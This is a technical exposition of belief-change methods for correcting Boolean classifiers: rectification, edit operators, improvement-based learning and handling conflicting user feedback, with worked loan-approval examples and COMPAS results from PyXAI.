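Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023) prove in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* that a classifier with a single yes/no label has only one possible rectification. This is because each input falls into one of four cases, and the postulates determine the label in each.

| What T requires for the input | New label |
|---|---|
| acceptance | accept |
| refusal | reject |
| nothing | as before |
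| both acceptance and refusal | as before |

We can build the corrected circuit without going through the inputs. Let T₁ be T with Y replaced by "true", and T₀ be T with Y replaced by "false". T requires acceptance where T₁ is true and T₀ is false, and refusal where T₀ is true and T₁ is false. If F is the old formula for acceptance, the new one is

(F and not (T₀ and not T₁)) or (T₁ and not T₀).

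For "if C, then not-Y", T₁ is not-C and T₀ is always true. The last part of the formula is then always false, and the rest reduces to "F and not-C". For the example neuron, this simplifies to "not-C and (A or B)".

The new circuit's size is at most proportional to the combined size of F and T, whereas the 2021 construction listed every input. The necessary steps also take polynomial time on OBDDs and SDDs, so a classifier compiled into either form can stay in that form after correction and remain easy to query. Both results assume that T contains only the features and the label. If it contains other variables, finding the corrected label of even one input can be NP-hard.

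*A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter form for single rules. Correcting F with the rule "if φ, then reject" produces "F and not-φ", and correcting it with "if φ, then accept" produces "F or φ".

If we apply conflicting rules one at a time, the result depends on their order, because the later rule overrides the earlier one. If we apply the lawyers' rule and then the loan officer's, the classifier accepts 111. In the opposite order, it rejects 111. It is therefore safer to check for conflicts before applying any rules.

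A rectified classifier can still be bad. In the main example of the 2023 paper, a bank's predictor approves both high-income customers who have not repaid an earlier loan and low-income customers with debts. Alice, an experienced employee, adds two rules. Low-income customers without debts should get a loan, and customers who have not repaid an earlier loan should not.

The corrected predictor approves exactly the customers who have a low income and have repaid a loan. It now refuses everyone with a high income, even those who have repaid a loan and have no debts. The original predictor already refused this last group. Rectification preserves that error because it corrects only the errors an expert has described, and neither of Alice's rules covers these customers.

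Before correcting the classifier, the lender can count the violations, as in an audit. The example neuron violates the lawyers' rule on one of the eight inputs, or one of the four with a default. Coste-Marquis and Marquis suggest that a high share of violations may be a reason to clean the training data and retrain.

### Corrected trees and forests

The reported experiments concern decision trees and related models rather than neural networks. A random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees, is easy to rectify because we can correct each tree separately. Every tree then gives the required label on the inputs a rule covers, so the forest does too.

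PyXAI, a software library from the same research group, demonstrates this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 US defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The figures come from PyXAI's *Rectification for Decision Trees* and *Rectification for Random Forests*.

| | Decision tree | Forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before the correction | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Nodes before | 1,079 | 89,814 |
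| Nodes after rectification | 3,559 | 290,854 |
| Nodes after simplification | 619 | 60,176 |

Rectification more than tripled the size of both models, but simplification made them smaller than the originals. One simplification uses known links between conditions. For example, anyone with more than three earlier offences also has more than two.

Neither demonstration gives the accuracy after the correction, and the decision tree's may well have fallen. The decision tree example starts with one person who was wrongly predicted not to reoffend. The sufficient reason for this prediction was that the person had no earlier offences, was not under 25 and had a "score factor" of 0. The demonstration then assumes a user knows that everyone who fits this description should be classified as a future reoffender.

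On the test data, 779 of the tree's 1,191 predictions of "will not reoffend" were correct. If the people covered by the rule are typical of this group, the correction creates nearly two errors for each one it removes. The classifier makes the same prediction for everyone who fits a sufficient reason, but an error about one of them does not show that it is wrong about the rest.

Audemard and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the rules from a more accurate model instead of a person. They start with a decision tree and a boosted tree, which adds up the scores of many small trees and is usually accurate but hard to analyse. Whenever the two classify an input differently, the method computes a sufficient reason for the boosted tree's decision, turns it into a rule and uses that rule to rectify the decision tree.

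In their loan example, the two models disagree on three kinds of customer. The decision tree approves a customer who earns between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars, has repaid a loan and has a permanent job. The boosted tree refuses this customer, and the salary alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The rule "if the salary is at most 30,000, then reject" corrects the decision tree's approval and resolves one of the other two disagreements.

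Rules obtained in this way never conflict, because they all follow from the same model, so they can be applied in any order. The researchers report that the method compares well with retraining the decision tree. The corrected tree can become much larger, exponentially so in the worst case, but finding sufficient reasons was still faster with it than with the boosted tree. The method guarantees only that the decision tree gets closer to the boosted tree, including its errors.

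### Corrections that spread to similar cases

Rectification changes a classifier's decisions only on inputs that the expert's rules cover. If an expert states that one applicant should get a loan, applicants who differ in a minor detail are still refused unless a rule covers them too. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, 2023) studies edit operators, which may also change decisions on inputs the expert did not mention.

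A positive edit takes a classifier and a batch of inputs that it should accept. It has to satisfy four postulates:

- The edited classifier accepts the whole batch.
- If the classifier already accepted the whole batch, nothing changes.
- Equivalent formulas lead to equivalent results.
- If the edited classifier also accepts some further inputs, adding these to the batch would have made no difference.

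Three simple operators satisfy all four postulates. When the classifier rejects part of the batch, the basic operator adds only the rejected inputs to those the classifier accepts, the trivial operator makes it accept every possible input, and the drastic operator makes it accept only the batch. The postulates therefore allow anything from no generalization to complete generalization, and even the loss of everything learned before.

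Two further operators use the number of features on which inputs differ. Dilation accepts all inputs within a certain distance of the old accepted ones and chooses the smallest distance that covers the batch. Min-generalization finds the old accepted inputs nearest to each new example and accepts everything "in between", that is, every input that agrees with both on the features they share. (As printed, its definition needs an extra clause for batches that the classifier already accepts, since otherwise it would keep only the batch and violate the second postulate.)

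The table shows what happens if an expert requires the example neuron to accept the input 101, an applicant with an income, no house and a default.

| Operator | Accepted inputs after the edit |
|---|---|
| Basic edit, which here equals rectification | 100, 010, 110, 111, 101 |
| Dilation | all except 001 |
| Min-generalization | 100, 101, 111 |
| Trivial | all eight |
| Drastic | 101 |

Min-generalization produces an absurd result. The accepted inputs nearest to 101 are 100 and 111, and 110 does not lie between either of them and 101. An expert's request to approve somebody with weaker credentials therefore makes the classifier stop approving 110, the applicant with an income, a house and no default.

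Min-generalization does better in the paper's own example. The original classifier approves only homeowners with a high income and no debts. Alice wants it to approve Bob, who has no debts and has repaid a loan, and Cindy and Dan, who own their homes and have repaid a loan but have debts. All three have low incomes. Min-generalization gives the rule "has repaid a loan, and owns a home or has no debts", which approves six of the 16 possible profiles. Dilation approves 14, including people whose only advantage is a high income. But min-generalization again rejects a profile that the original classifier accepted, a debt-free homeowner with a high income who has not repaid a loan.

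Schwind and colleagues also prove a representation theorem. An operator satisfies the postulates exactly when each classifier has a function f that turns any batch W into the new set of accepted inputs and meets these conditions:

1. f(W) contains W.
2. If the classifier accepts all of W, f(W) is the old set of accepted inputs.
3. Equivalent classifiers have the same f.
4. If W ⊆ W′ ⊆ f(W), then f(W′) = f(W).

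Repeating an edit therefore has no further effect. The theorem is less informative than the corresponding one for revision, which reduces every operator to a ranking of worlds. Here the four conditions restate the four postulates almost word for word, so we still have to choose how far a correction should spread.

We can define negative edits, which make the classifier reject a batch, by swapping acceptance and rejection. When we combine the two kinds, one edit can undo the other. In the paper's example, Alice also wants to refuse Emir, whose only advantage is that he owns his home. If we first dilate the accepted inputs to include Bob, Cindy and Dan, and then dilate the rejected inputs to include Emir, the classifier rejects all four. To avoid this, we can let one edit generalize and have the other change only the inputs it names.

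### Learning through small shifts in plausibility

Rectification and edits assume that the expert is always right. Training data often contain errors, so a learning method should not accept every example immediately. Improvement operators change beliefs more cautiously. Each time a piece of information arrives, they make it slightly more plausible, and after enough repetitions it becomes a belief.

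*Iterated Belief Change as Learning* turns this idea into a learning method. The classifier gives every input x a whole number κ(x), where a lower number means that acceptance is more plausible, and accepts x if κ(x) is at most a threshold. An example updates the numbers as follows:

- If the example is positive, each input's number rises by its distance from the example.
- If the example is negative, each input's number rises by its distance from the example's opposite, the input in which every feature has the other value.
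- The method then subtracts the same amount from all numbers so that the lowest is 0.

A positive example therefore counts most in favor of similar inputs, and a negative one counts most against them. Finally, the method chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the examples seen so far. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive examples and the share of negative examples that the classifier gets right.

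We can train such a classifier on three examples of the neuron's function.

| Input | After "accept 100" | After "reject 101" | After "accept 111" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 010 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two applicants differ only in the default, so after two examples the numbers depend only on C. The third example shows that a default is not always decisive. A threshold of 1 then separates the examples, and the classifier accepts 100, 010, 110 and 111. It has learned the whole function from three of its eight rows, though another three might be less informative. The order of the examples doesn't affect the result, whereas lexicographic revision gives the latest information the most weight.

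Because distances add up feature by feature, this version of the method always produces a function that a single neuron can compute. To find a feature's weight, we take the positive examples and the opposites of the negative ones, and count how many more of these have the feature at 1 than at 0. For the positive examples 100, 010 and 111, the weights of A, B and C are 1, 1 and −1, so the classifier is the neuron A + B − C ≥ 1. If we train a classifier this way on all four rows of "exclusive or", both weights are zero and it gives every input the same output.

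The researchers tested the method on 58 classification datasets with up to 12,684 examples and 1,203 features. They compared it with eight standard methods at their default settings and with a baseline that always predicts the more common class. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing.

The new method clearly beat the baseline and was about as accurate as naive Bayes, but it was less accurate than methods such as neural networks. We would expect this, because naive Bayes also amounts to a single neuron, while a network with hidden layers can learn how features interact.

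The method did best on recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. The paper describes its recall as slightly better than that of the other methods in one place and as comparable in another, so any advantage is small. High recall is valuable in medical screening, where a missed case can be harmful. But a classifier that labels every case positive has a recall of 100%, so recall is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms.

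### When users' corrections conflict

Corrections often come from several people who disagree. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, consider systems that show users rules as explanations and let them reply with their own rules. The knowledge base contains recorded decisions and general explanations, and the explanations may be wrong. Rago and Martinez do not assume that an exact formula for the classifier is available.

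A correction can therefore cause a conflict even if it concerns a new case. In one of their examples, a user gives the right class for an input with no recorded decision. This contradicts none of the data, but it contradicts a general explanation that excludes this class for all inputs of that kind, so either the explanation or the correction has to change.

Rago and Martinez argue that the choice should depend on how far the system can trust its users:

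| Stage | Who gives feedback | What takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development | a single user, such as a developer | the feedback |
| Evaluation | a small group, such as domain experts | neither |
| Deployment | a large number of users | the existing knowledge |

Suppose the lawyers' rule, "if C, then reject", is already in the knowledge base, and a user adds "if A and B, then accept". During development, the new rule would replace the old one where they conflict, so the system would accept 111. After deployment, the system would keep the lawyers' rule and perhaps adopt the new one only for applicants without a default. During evaluation, either rule could take priority.

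The usual requirement that the result always include the new information suits only the development stage. Weaker versions allow the system to accept part of a correction, but Rago and Martinez warn that this can introduce bias. For example, a rule that a user intended for everyone could end up applying only to an ethnic minority. They do not construct operators for the three stages or test any with users, so how well such a system would work is still unknown.

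### From the edited formula to the network

All these corrections change a formula but leave the network's weights the same. Rago and Martinez note that the logical representation can drift from the model as feedback accumulates, and suggest measuring the distance between the two to decide when to retrain. Applicants still get the old decisions until the lender deploys the corrected circuit, adds a wrapper around the network or retrains it.

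Deploying the circuit gives exactly the corrected decisions and keeps them open to audit. But the lender first has to compile the network into a circuit, which is feasible only if the network is small or has a favourable structure.

A wrapper is a short program that checks the rules before it uses the network's answer. For a classifier with two classes, it can carry out rectification exactly:

1. Check whether T allows acceptance of the input and whether it allows refusal.
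2. If T allows only one of them, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, return the network's answer.

For the lawyers' rule, the wrapper refuses everyone with a default and leaves all other decisions to the network. This works for a network of any size because it doesn't require a formula for the network. Edits that spread are harder to make with a wrapper. To carry out a dilation, the wrapper would have to check whether the network accepts any input within a given distance of the current one, which can require running a solver for each decision.

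The lender must also explain the whole system's decisions rather than the network's. For input 110, "A and B" is a sufficient reason in the original neuron, but under the lawyers' rule an income and a house are no longer enough. The remaining sufficient reasons are "A and not-C" and "B and not-C". A solver can find them from the rule and the network's constraints.

Retraining changes the weights but does not guarantee the correction. Coste-Marquis and Marquis note that even simple models such as perceptrons and decision trees can still misclassify an example after training on it with the right label. We can see this by training the example neuron on 111 with the label "reject". The update lowers each of the three weights and raises the threshold by the step size.

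| Step size | New condition for firing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05A + 0.85B − 1.15C ≥ 0.62 | still accepts 111 |
| 0.2 | 0.95A + 0.75B − 1.25C ≥ 0.72 | rejects 111, with no other changes |
| 0.3 | 0.85A + 0.65B − 1.35C ≥ 0.82 | rejects 111, but also 010 |

The correction fails with the smallest step, and the largest step makes the network reject an applicant with a house and no default whom it had previously approved. The rectified formula is useful even if the lender never deploys it, because it specifies what the new network should do. A solver can compare the formula with the network and find any input on which they differ.

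Some corrections require changing the network's structure. Suppose the lender wants to accept 001 in addition to the four inputs the example neuron already accepts. A single neuron would then have to accept 001 and 111 but reject 011 and 101. These pairs are the two diagonals of one face of the cube, so no plane can separate them, and the lender would need a hidden layer or a wrapper.
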